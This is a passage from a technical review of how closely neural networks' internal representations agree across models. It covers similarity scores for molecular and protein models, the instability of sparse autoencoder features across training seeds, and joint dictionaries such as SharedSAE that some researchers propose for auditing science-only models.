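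Models that took the same type of input were strongly aligned with each other. Models that read molecules as text also aligned with models that took three-dimensional coordinates, with CKNNA scores above the best that Huh and co-authors had found between vision and language. This is partly because the small molecules in this test were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a string listing the atoms and bonds contained most of the relevant information. The workshop version of *Universally Converging Representations of Matter*, which covered 49 models, called the alignment across input types "modest" for molecules and materials.

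Proteins gave the strongest result, with sequence models and structure models aligning nearly twice as well as the best cases for small molecules. This makes biological sense, since a protein's sequence largely determines how it folds. However, the list includes ESM3 and ProstT5 twice each, once with sequences as input and once with structures. Alignment between a network's two entries is not evidence that separately trained networks converge.

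Edamadaka and colleagues' result on language models is the closest to the proposal. They gave the models molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters (ethanol is CCO). The language models aligned strongly with chemistry models trained on such strings, and matched the interatomic potentials about as well as those chemistry models did. So a model trained on human text can arrange molecules somewhat as a science-only model does. But the language models were processing chemical notation, and the comparison does not connect that arrangement to the words people use about molecules. Simple properties of the strings could also produce some of the agreement. Molecules with nearly the same string contain nearly the same elements, so they would tend to be neighbours even in a model that had learned very little chemistry.

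### Accuracy, training data and shared failure

Edamadaka and colleagues also report that representations converge as models improve. On materials, the more accurately a model predicted energies, the more its activations resembled those of UMA Medium, the most accurate model. Shared training data could explain some of this, because the test materials came from OMat24, a dataset that UMA Medium and many of the other models had trained on. Training on it would make models both more accurate on this test and more alike. The trend also appeared among models with the same architecture and training data but different sizes, which is better evidence of convergence.

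On small molecules, the models converged towards a different model, a version of Orb V3. The MACE-OFF family predicted the energies of these molecules well but aligned only weakly with the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that MACE-OFF learned a narrower solution, since Orb V3 does much better on a more varied set of molecules. Even so, MACE-OFF shows that two models can be good at the same task even when their representations have rather different geometries.

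For familiar materials, the similarity between models' representations depended more on training data than on architecture. Models with the eSEN architecture trained on the OMat24 dataset were more similar to models with the EquiformerV2 architecture trained on the same data than to eSEN models trained on a different dataset. On large molecules unlike anything in most of the models' training data, the models instead clustered by architecture.

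Nearly all of the models also predicted the energies of these large molecules badly, yet their activations contained almost the same information, as measured by information imbalance. Edamadaka and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto a representation that lacks key features of the molecules. If two models distinguish large molecules by little more than size, for instance, their representations will place the same molecules close together. A high score can therefore come from a shared failure to represent something, and an auditor who compared a science-only model with another model on unusual inputs might get a high score even though neither had the concept in question. The score also depends on the measure, since local alignment was higher for the familiar structures and global alignment for the unfamiliar ones.

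### Would the scientific results survive calibration?

Edamadaka and colleagues did not calibrate their scores. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues proposed recalculating the trend between the scores and accuracy to see whether it holds, but they did not do so.

Several facts suggest that the local results will hold up. The study used one layer per model instead of searching many layers for the best match. With 25 neighbours among 50,000 structures, the chance level for neighbour overlap is 0.0005. CKNNA also kept its trend when Gröger and colleagues calibrated it on vision and language models. The trend on small molecules is less secure because it was measured with distance correlation on only 1,000 structures, and the chance level of measures built from all pairwise distances tends to rise with width.

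Astronomy offers some independent support for local convergence. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues tested eleven families of models on images and spectra of galaxies. Local alignment, but not global alignment, rose with how well a simple probe could recover physical properties such as redshift and stellar mass, including when one model received spectra and the other images.

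*Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials* (Li and Walsh, 2025) found the opposite pattern in interatomic potentials. It compared seven potentials atom by atom, describing each atom by how similar its activations were to those of a set of reference atoms. Global agreement was substantial, with scores above 0.86 between versions of one model, MACE. But neighbour overlap was below 0.38 for every pair of models, and close to zero between the Orb-v3 models and the equivariant ones, whose internal vectors rotate with the input by design. An untrained network showed no chemical structure, so the global agreement came from training.

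The near-zero scores are hard to reconcile with the results of Edamadaka and colleagues, who found strong local alignment between MACE and one type of Orb V3. Shi and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from the measures, the data, or the fact that one study compared single atoms and the other compared averages over whole structures. Someone would need to apply both measures to the same activations to find out which.

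Li and Walsh also compared a difference between two inputs, which is closer to what a label describes. In each model, they subtracted the vector for one crystal form of titanium dioxide from the vector for another. The cosine similarity between the other models' differences and the largest MACE model's ranged from 0.14 to 0.47. When they compared vectors for a single material, a sodium-based oxide, five of the six other models had a similarity to MACE of at least 0.79. The titanium dioxide result covers only one pair of crystals, but an auditor trying to label a feature for crystal structure would need such differences to be similar across models.

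### From geometry to labels

Even with a perfect score on neighbour overlap or CKA, an auditor would not know where to put a label, because neither measure changes when all of one model's activations are rotated. The auditor would still need a map between the two models.

A score also does not identify the concepts that produced it. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026) examined two potentials, ORB-v3 and UMA-S, in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*. In the early layers of both, each atom's nearest neighbours in the embedding space were atoms of the same element. Two models' neighbours could therefore match well in those layers because both models had grouped the oxygen atoms together, whatever else they had learned.

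The score can also barely change when a concept is missing. If one model has 50 independent features with equal variance and a second model has only 49 of them, their CKA is √(49/50), or about 0.99. With one of 1,000 features missing, it would be about 0.9995. These scores therefore help little with premise 4, which requires the auditor to notice the one feature that has no counterpart.

A low score is also inconclusive, because two models can represent the same property even when their neighbourhoods differ. ORB-v3 and UMA-S differ in which atoms they place close together, but when Stepurko and Laulainen fitted a linear map between them, a linear predictor trained on one model's activations kept most of its accuracy on the other's. A linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others. This changes which points are neighbours without destroying the information that a linear predictor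 needs.

Finally, a similarity score weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not later layers use it. Predictors trained on the activations of ORB-v3 and UMA-S explained 89% and 91% of the variation in materials' band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. Neither model was trained on band gap. Both models could represent it in the same way without using it to calculate energies and forces.

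## Matching sparse features between training runs and between models

Researchers can also compare two models by training a sparse autoencoder on each and looking for matching latents. If 40% of the latents match, the two models might share only 40% of their features, or they might share nearly all of them but have autoencoders that split them up differently. Training two autoencoders on the same model helps distinguish these explanations. Any failure to match must then come from the autoencoders or the matching method, so this match rate gives a rough ceiling for comparisons between different models.

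### Two dictionaries for one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) ran this control on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one of its MLPs (the parts of the network that process each token separately). The two training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random seed.

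The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 12 in one might correspond to latent 30,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose therefore looked for the one-to-one pairing π that maximises the total similarity

Σ cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i))

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i in the first dictionary and d′_π(i) is the direction of its partner in the second. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently. The result can differ from pairing the closest latents first. For example, suppose A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Starting with the closest pair, A1 and B1, leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

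The algorithm gives every latent a partner, so Paulo and Belrose also needed a threshold. They ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Pythia-160M has 768 activations per position. In that many dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with a given latent, so matches at 0.7 are very unlikely to occur by chance. But two directions that pass the threshold can still be 45 degrees apart.

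Only 42% of the latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, 30% of the dictionary's 131,000 latents were shared. The matching algorithm made little difference, since pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour gave almost the same fraction.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of the latents in one autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so some latents may never recur.

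Some of these one-off latents had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model could distinguish texts that activated the latent from texts that didn't 86.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The latent's assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A single dictionary can therefore miss a feature that people could easily name, although latents that recurred in more runs had better labels on average.

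With a 42% ceiling on matches, about 5,900 of a dictionary's 10,240 latents would have no counterpart even in a second dictionary for the same model. An auditor who treated every unmatched latent as a concept unique to the science-only model would get thousands of false alarms.

### What survives a change of seed

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often each latent reappears across runs. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it did so in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable, and the average latent reappeared in 75% of runs. These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose partly because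 the test ignores the encoder, which makes it easier to pass, and the dictionaries are half the size.

To compare how much stable and unstable latents mattered, they deleted latents of each kind from the autoencoder's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Unstable latents fire less often, so they deleted four of them for every stable one. Deleting the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions.

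Stable and unstable latents also had different kinds of labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable labels and 32% of the stable ones. GPT-5 could tell with 88% accuracy whether a latent was stable from its label alone. In text, the latents that depend on the seed respond mostly to fragments of spelling, so an auditor could ignore many of them without losing much. This may not be true for proteins, where the equivalent of a spelling fragment is a short run of amino acids, which could be a binding motif that the auditor wants to name.

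The individual unstable latents differed between runs but occupied a similar region of activation space. Their directions had an effective dimension of about 60% of GPT-2's width, compared with 80% for the stable latents. The main directions of that region, computed from one run, described the unstable latents of other runs well. This resembles the artificial example in which autoencoders recovered a plane but not the individual features within it. However, the region in GPT-2 has about 460 dimensions, too many to name as a plane could be, so an auditor would have to divide it up before labelling it.

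When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but the latents could still get high scores for their labels. An auditor of a science-only model could therefore use stability to discard latents that reflect the input more than anything the model has learned, like those Simon and Zou found after scrambling ESM-2.

### Sparsity, training length and dictionary size

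The ceiling is not a fixed property of a model. Gerasimov and colleagues trained several types of autoencoder on the same GPT-2 layer, all with 16,384 latents:

| Type of autoencoder | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

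The L1 version was the most reproducible, but it reconstructed the activations less well. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with an L1 penalty, which helps to explain why earlier studies of GPT-2 reported that over 90% of latents were shared. Those studies used ReLU autoencoders with smaller dictionaries. In Paulo and Belrose's own experiments, using larger dictionaries or more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. But when Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at around 8%.

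Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much sharper effect of sparsity in Pythia-70M. They trained top-k autoencoders with 8,192 latents from three seeds and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other autoencoders. After a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at a time and 56% with 128 active, but only 3% with 256. With 256 active, most latents rarely or never fired, and even among those that fired often enough to analyse, only about 16% were stable.

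Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found much less overlap between runs in the same layer of the same model. Fewer than 10% of the latents in their ordinary top-k dictionaries had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run. The gap between under 10% and 64% must therefore come from how the two teams trained and compared their dictionaries. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries were twice as large, which would lower the overlap. Training length may also have contributed. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, only 15% of the latents they could classify were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion.

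Dictionaries trained from different seeds can differ even when each has a low reconstruction error. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited computing power, the reconstruction error can appear to have settled while the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds is still within 1.5% of its chance level. An auditor might easily train a dictionary for an obscure scientific model on too little data and not be able to tell from the reconstruction error.

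Jedryszek and Crook raised the overlap by adding a penalty on the size of the autoencoder's weights. Among latents that stayed active, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also made roughly 90% of the latents inactive, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 active in the dictionary they examined most closely. They suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have achieved much the same result. Either way, much of the instability comes from the choice of autoencoder, so a match rate between two models means little without the match rate between autoencoders trained on a single model with the same recipe.

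### Predicting stability from a single run

Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which latents would recur. They gave a simple classifier six statistics for each latent, including how often and how strongly it fires and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. The classifier ranked a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% using firing frequency alone.

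The best single statistic, at 82%, was neighbour crowding, which is the average cosine similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to offer more ways to divide up the same space.

Crowding might have made false matches easier, since a latent with many neighbours could pass the 0.7 threshold by matching the wrong one. To check, the researchers measured the correlation between latents' activations. The median was 0.90 for matched latents and at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, so most of these matches seem genuine.

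A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance (41%) until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model, which raised it to 77%. Rescaling doesn't require stability labels, so an auditor could do the same for a protein model. The auditor would still need to check the classifier against a few repeat runs on the protein model, because the only evidence that crowding predicts stability comes from language models.

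### Transformer and Mamba

A same-model ceiling makes it possible to judge how much two separately trained models share. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia-160M, a Transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads and instead carries information between positions in a running state that it updates at each token. Both models were trained on the same text and split it into tokens in the same way.

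Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents on every layer of both models, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba. They then ran a million tokens through both models and recorded when each latent fired. Since the directions belong to different activation spaces, they compared activations instead. For each Pythia latent i, they found the Mamba latent, in any layer, whose activations correlated with it most strongly:

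ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(zᵢ, z′ⱼ)

where zᵢ and z′ⱼ are the activations of the two latents over all the tokens. The best of almost 600,000 candidates will score well partly by luck, so Wang and colleagues also used random autoencoders with the same number of latents and the same sparsity as Mamba's. They added two further comparisons: a second Pythia model trained from another seed, and a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

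| What the Pythia latents were matched to | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random autoencoders | below about 0.2 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation appears even without changing the model. Retraining the autoencoders lowers the correlation by 0.194, using a separately trained Pythia lowers it by another 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowers it by only 0.044 more. These differences may not add up this way for individual latents, and the search for matches covered twice as many layers in Mamba as in the second Pythia. Still, if chance is about 0.2, the correlation for Mamba is roughly 80% of the way from chance to the same-model ceiling. Wang and colleagues reached the same general conclusion with 2.8-billion-parameter models of both types and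 with other kinds of autoencoder.

A latent in one of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its best match at about the same relative depth in Mamba's 24 layers. Individual neurons matched much less well than latents, with an average of 0.291, so the autoencoders helped reveal what the models share.

Wang and colleagues' result is good evidence that different architectures share features, but architecture is only one of the differences that matter to an auditor. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text with the same vocabulary and task, whereas a protein model and a language model differ in all three. The result suggests that a difference in architecture would be a minor obstacle to finding matching features, but it doesn't show how much a difference in data would matter.

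Latents with simpler activation patterns, as rated by GPT-4o, also tended to have better matches. Correlations near 1 mostly came from latents that fired on a single word, punctuation mark or part of a word. More complex latents often had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both latents in a pair appeared to respond to the same theme, because each fired more strongly on different examples of it. Most latents with correlations below about 0.2 made no sense to a human reader.

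### Groups of related features

Matching latents individually ignores the relationships between them. If a model has latents for "happy", "angry" and "afraid", their directions form a pattern, and another model might have the same pattern even if it is rotated in activation space. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) looked for shared patterns of this kind in pairs of models from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families.

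They also paired latents by how strongly their activations correlated. They then removed latents that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose latents had no word in common among their five most activating tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Usually about 20% of the pairs remained, but only 7% did for the two Llama models.

Lan and colleagues then put the decoder directions of the surviving latents into two tables, with partners in the same row, and compared the tables using singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). This method drops the minor directions of variation from each table. It then finds the pair of directions, one in each table, along which the positions of the paired latents correlate most strongly, repeats the search for further pairs, and averages the top correlations. Rotating either model's activations does not change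 the score. To estimate the chance level, they shuffled the rows so that latents had the wrong partners.

The middle layers were the most similar. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA similarity was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. A second measure, which compares the distances between latents in one model with the distances between their matches in the other, gave only 0.195, though this was still far above chance. Whole representations were also less similar across models in the distances between items than in which items were related.

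The score of 0.70 applies only to latents that had already been selected for firing on similar words, so it doesn't mean that 70% of features are shared. A strong correlation between activations also doesn't guarantee that the features are arranged similarly. In some comparisons, pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 had an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

Lan and colleagues also scored groups of latents that fired on related words. The table below gives the scores for one pair of layers in each family, with the scores for shuffled pairs in brackets.

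| Group | Pythia 70M and 160M | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |

Emotions scored well in both families, but the ranking was otherwise inconsistent. Countries came second in Pythia, while in Gemma their score was not clearly better than chance (p = 0.07). Some groups were also small, and shuffled pairs tend to score higher in small groups. The emotions group in Pythia had 24 pairs, compared with 228 for time. The results support the idea that related latents have similar arrangements in different language models, but they don't establish which subjects are most universal.

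Lan and colleagues compared only models with the same tokenizer, because they paired latents that fire on the same tokens. They also tried pairing latents by meaning alone, which doesn't require shared inputs. This method worked for some examples but not consistently, and it can't be used on a science-only model whose latents have no labels yet.

### Comparing biological models

Matching should be easier between two scientific models that accept the same kind of data. Single-cell models, for example, learn from measurements of gene activity in individual cells. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* applies sparse autoencoders to three of them, scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. It finds latents for a wide range of biological signals and for technical effects of the measurements, but the models encode this information differently depending on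 their architecture and training.

That difference is compatible with *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which reports the same broad kinds of organisation in Geneformer and scGPT. Two dictionaries can both contain many latents related to known biology without having the same latents. The models also receive different versions of the data. Geneformer gets genes ranked by their activity, while scGPT gets the activity values themselves.

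An earlier version of *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, which covered only scGPT and scFoundation, found that many latents captured information about cell types from several experiments but often did not combine it into one general representation. If a model had separate latents for T cells from two laboratories, matching either one to a text model's feature for T cells would give it the label "T cell", which leaves out the role of the laboratory.

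Wang and colleagues' design would suit scGPT and Geneformer well. A researcher could run the same cells through both models and correlate their latents gene by gene. Making the same comparison between two dictionaries trained on scGPT would give the ceiling for how closely the latents could match. The difference between that ceiling and the match with Geneformer would be a better measure of how differently the two models encode biology.

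*Structural Locality Differentiates Residue-Tokenised Bidirectional and Causal Protein Language Model Families* compares the autoencoder latents of two protein models, ESM-2, which uses the amino acids on both sides of a position, and RITA, which predicts each amino acid only from those before it. At all nine depths tested, ESM-2's latents had stronger structural locality, which broadly means that the places where a latent fires lie closer together in the protein's structure. The result held for autoencoders trained from different seeds, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain it. But this is an average difference across latents, and it doesn't show which of ESM-2's latents RITA lacks, or whether the cause is the architecture or the training task.

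Whitfield and co-authors (2026) instead tested eight protein models from two families, ESM2 and AMPLIFY, for 22 concepts from annotations of human proteins. The concepts emerged through the layers in a similar order across models. Basic chemical properties and short motifs were easiest to recover from early layers, followed by local folding patterns and then larger functional units called domains. The amount of training computation and the choice of training data affected how easily they could recover concepts more than the number of parameters did.

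*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) classes this study as supervised probing, in which researchers train a probe on labelled examples of a concept they have chosen instead of matching latents. Probing avoids the instability of dictionaries because the researchers' labels determine what to look for. It can show that both families represent a known concept, which supports premise 1 for the 22 concepts tested, but it can't reveal concepts that nobody thought to label.

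Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used probes to compare how scGPT, which was trained on cells, and versions of Cell2Sentence use their inputs. Cell2Sentence adapts language models such as Pythia and Gemma to read a cell as a list of gene names ordered by activity. Probes on both kinds of model identified broad types of blood and brain cell almost perfectly. When the researchers traced the probes' predictions back to individual genes, the most influential ones included known marker genes for the cell type much more often than a ranking by activity would predict. So a model first trained on human text and a model trained on cells can both support the same biological distinction using some of the same evidence. But the probes were trained on cell-type labels, so this doesn't show that the two models have matching features that an auditor could find without those labels.

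### Unstable latents and missing features

An auditor who finds no match for a latent can narrow down why by training several dictionaries on each model. If the latent doesn't recur in other dictionaries for its own model, the missing match is uninformative. If it recurs in nearly all of them but never appears in the reference model's dictionaries, a real difference between the models is more likely.

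Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for each latent by subtracting its best correlation with the second Pythia from its best correlation with Mamba. The two correlations were within 0.05 of each other for more than 60% of latents, and the difference was between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90%. A much lower correlation with Mamba could indicate a feature that Pythia has and Mamba lacks, but they could not identify any feature specific to one architecture. A complex feature can also have a low correlation because the two models respond most strongly to different examples of it, and the method could not distinguish such cases from missing features.

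They warn that the same problem could affect crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several models at once. The problem is a serious limitation for premise 4 even in a favourable setting, where both models process the same text and the researchers could train as many dictionaries as they needed.

Discarding unstable latents before matching would reduce the false alarms, but it could also remove what the auditor is looking for. Latents that fire rarely are less likely to recur across runs, and a science-only model that had learned something about people might use it on only a few inputs. A weight penalty that deactivates most of the dictionary carries the same risk. Pooling the latents from every run, merging near-duplicates and keeping those found in only one run would be safer. The auditor could then examine the most stable latents first and check the rare ones on inputs where information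 about people would be useful to the model.

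## Dictionaries trained on several models at once

A joint dictionary learns one list of latents for all the models, which avoids the mismatches between separately trained dictionaries. If the training works, latent 500 stands for the same thing in every model, and an auditor has to label it only once. But the training also pushes the models' latents to agree, so their agreement is harder to interpret than it would be between separately trained dictionaries.

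### One list of latents, several models

The language models Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3 1B have 2,048 and 1,152 activations per position, so a direction in one model's activation space doesn't exist in the other's. They can still share a numbered list of latents if each latent has a separate direction in each model. The general recipe is:

1. Run corresponding inputs through all the models and record an activation vector xₘ from each model m.
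2. Give each model its own encoder, which turns xₘ into a list with one number per latent.
3. Choose a small set of latents to keep active for this input in every model, and set all the others to zero. What remains of each list is that model's code, zₘ.
4. Give each model its own decoder, Dₘ, which turns a code back into that model's activations.
5. Train all the encoders and decoders to reduce the loss

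L = Σₘ ‖xₘ − Dₘ(zₘ)‖² + λ Σₘ≠ₙ ‖xₙ − Dₙ(zₘ)‖²

The first sum is each model's ordinary reconstruction error. The second is the cross-reconstruction error, which is the error in reconstructing one model's activations from another model's code. Suppose latent 500 responded to water in model A and to temperature in model B. Decoding A's code with B's decoder would then add B's temperature direction wherever A had detected water, and the error would be large. Training reduces this error by making latent 500 respond to the same thing in both models.

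*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, an earlier and simpler design. It sums the encoders' outputs into a single code, which every decoder uses. The crosscoder therefore needs no cross-reconstruction term, but computing the code requires all the models.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, removed that requirement. At each training step they picked one model at random, encoded a batch of its activations, and used the code to reconstruct the activations of every model. They trained a dictionary of 6,144 latents on three vision models: DINOv2, trained on images alone; SigLIP, trained on images paired with text; and ViT, trained to classify images.

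They then measured how evenly each latent's firing was spread across the models, on a scale where 1 means it fired equally often in all three. A latent that fires equally often in two models and never in the third scores log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. The scores clustered around 1 and 0.6, so many latents fired about equally often in all three models, and another large group fired mostly in two. This score doesn't measure whether a latent fires on the same image patches in each model. When one of a model's most important latents fired on a patch, it also fired on that patch in both other models only about 27–34% of the time, on average.

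Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an ordinary dictionary on each model and matched its directions to those of the joint dictionary. The share of latents with a match above 0.5 cosine similarity was 38% for ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. It was zero for random directions. The researchers suggest that joint training finds concepts that may not emerge when each model has its own dictionary. But the dictionaries may differ for the same reasons that two ordinary dictionaries trained on one model do. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, two such dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents under a stricter criterion. Without a similar comparison for the vision models, the low percentages don't show that the unmatched latents are new.

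*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) made the third step of the recipe stricter. SPARC adds up the encoders' outputs, picks the k latents with the highest totals, and allows only those to be active in any model. The researchers applied it to the vision model DINO and to the image and text halves of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. On a score for whether latents represented the same labelled concepts across models, SPARC reached 0.80 and the Universal SAE 0.22. When each model selected its own latents, 49% of the latents fired in some models but never in others. Shared selection necessarily reduced this to zero, because it activates the same latents in every model.

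### Four language models in one dictionary

*SharedSAE* combines these ideas for language models. It covers Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which come from four developers and split text into tokens differently. One model may have a single token for "1989" where another has "198" and "9". To align the tokens, the method extends each model's window until all four windows contain the same text, then takes the activations at the last token of each. In 93% of cases one token per model was enough. *SharedSAE* trains a dictionary of 32,768 latents, with 128 active at a time, on activations from 3.9 million aligned positions in English web pages.

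*SharedSAE* makes joint training work with two changes to how latents are selected. First, it rescales each model's encoder output to length one before adding the outputs together, because typical activations differ in size between the models by a factor of about a thousand. Without rescaling, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total. Second, half the time during training, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four. This prepares the encoders to work separately, since an auditor will normally want to run one model at a time. When Gemma's encoder selected latents on its own, its reconstruction score was 0.73 with this training step and 0.16 without it.

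With each model running alone, the joint dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in activations. Dictionaries dedicated to a single model explained 83.1%, so the joint dictionary explained 96.6% as much. Replacing the models' real activations with the joint dictionary's reconstructions harmed next-word predictions only slightly more than replacing them with the dedicated dictionaries' reconstructions.

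The researchers measured agreement by correlating each latent's activations in one model with its activations in another on the same text. For the dedicated dictionaries, they paired each latent with its best match, and the first two rows of the table give the resulting correlations.

| Dictionaries compared | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Dedicated dictionaries for different models | 0.43 |
| Two dedicated dictionaries for Qwen3, from different seeds | 0.77 |
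| SharedSAE, each model selecting its own latents | 0.79 |
| SharedSAE, all models selecting together | 0.90 |

The correlation of 0.79 is 1.8 times that for separately trained dictionaries. It is also slightly above the figure for two dictionaries of the same model, which suggests that much of what post-hoc matching misses is due to the instability of dictionaries. However, the researchers measured the same-model figure on less text and for only one pair of seeds. For a typical latent and pair of models, the two models shared 31.5 of the 50 positions where the latent fired most strongly, compared with 13.5 for matched latents from separately trained dictionaries.

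Agreement was less complete on individual tokens. When each model selected its own 128 latents, an average of 59 appeared in all four selections, compared with about three expected by chance. With only those 59, the dictionary still explained 72.5% of the variance.

### Do the labels carry over?

An auditor mainly needs to know whether a label written for one model is true of another, which matters more than these correlations. The researchers tested this on 100 latents, chosen to include rare and common ones. A language model described each latent, and an automated procedure scored the description separately in each of the four models. It scored clarity (whether the description is specific), responsiveness (whether the latent fires on the concept described), purity (whether it fires on little else) and faithfulness (whether changing the latent affects the model's behaviour as described).

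Few labels were good enough to test. Only 10.6% of the combinations of label and model reached a clarity of 0.9, although the dedicated dictionaries did no better, at 4–10%. For the transfer test, the researchers kept labels that reached 0.9 in at least one model, which was 17% of those they evaluated, and averaged their scores over the models:

| Score | In models where the label was clear | Across models, if clear in at least one |
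|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Responsiveness | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Purity | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Faithfulness | 0.28 | 0.21 |

A clear label usually fit only slightly less well in another model. But this result depends on fewer than twenty latents, and the averages appear to include the model in which each label qualified, which would make the transfer look better than it was. The purity scores are also low in every model. Even in the original model, many of these latents fired on things their labels didn't mention.

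A second test gave a much better result. The researchers labeled 90 latents in each of the four models without seeing the labels from the other models, and all four labels named the same concept for 88 of them. However, they drew most of these latents from a group selected for strong agreement between models. When a latent's strongest activations fall on the same passages in every model, all four labels are based on much the same examples.

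Simpler latents are easier to label. Latent 8319 fires about 50 times in 100,000 tokens, and its 15 strongest activations occur at the same places in all four models, each time on the word "free", so the label "free" clearly works for all four.

### What the latents do

*SharedSAE* also tested whether the latents have similar effects. It scored labelled latents on how closely they were tied to particular inputs and how strongly they affected particular outputs, then compared the scores between models. The correlations were 0.52 for inputs and 0.48 for outputs. These figures don't establish that the effects are the same, because two latents could have equal output scores while promoting completely different words.

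The researchers tested that more directly by adding a latent's direction to each model's activations and listing the 30 words it made most likely. The median overlap between two models' lists was 19%, compared with zero for mismatched latents. True agreement is probably higher, because the method counts only identical strings. For example, a latent for layers of rock promoted words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

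The researchers used 12 latents to steer the models' writing. Latents for broad topics generally worked, but latents for particular kinds of token did not. The rock-layer latent made all four models write about geology, while a latent that fired on the names of months never made any of them mention months more often. The label "months" would correctly describe what activates that latent, but an auditor would be wrong to expect the latent to control whether a model writes about months.

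### Adding a model later

A joint dictionary would be most useful for the proposal if an auditor could label it once and attach a science-only model afterwards. *SharedSAE* does this by freezing the existing encoders and decoders and training a new encoder and decoder for the added model. The original models select latents for each piece of text and the new encoder learns to work with those selections, but half the time it has to select latents by itself.

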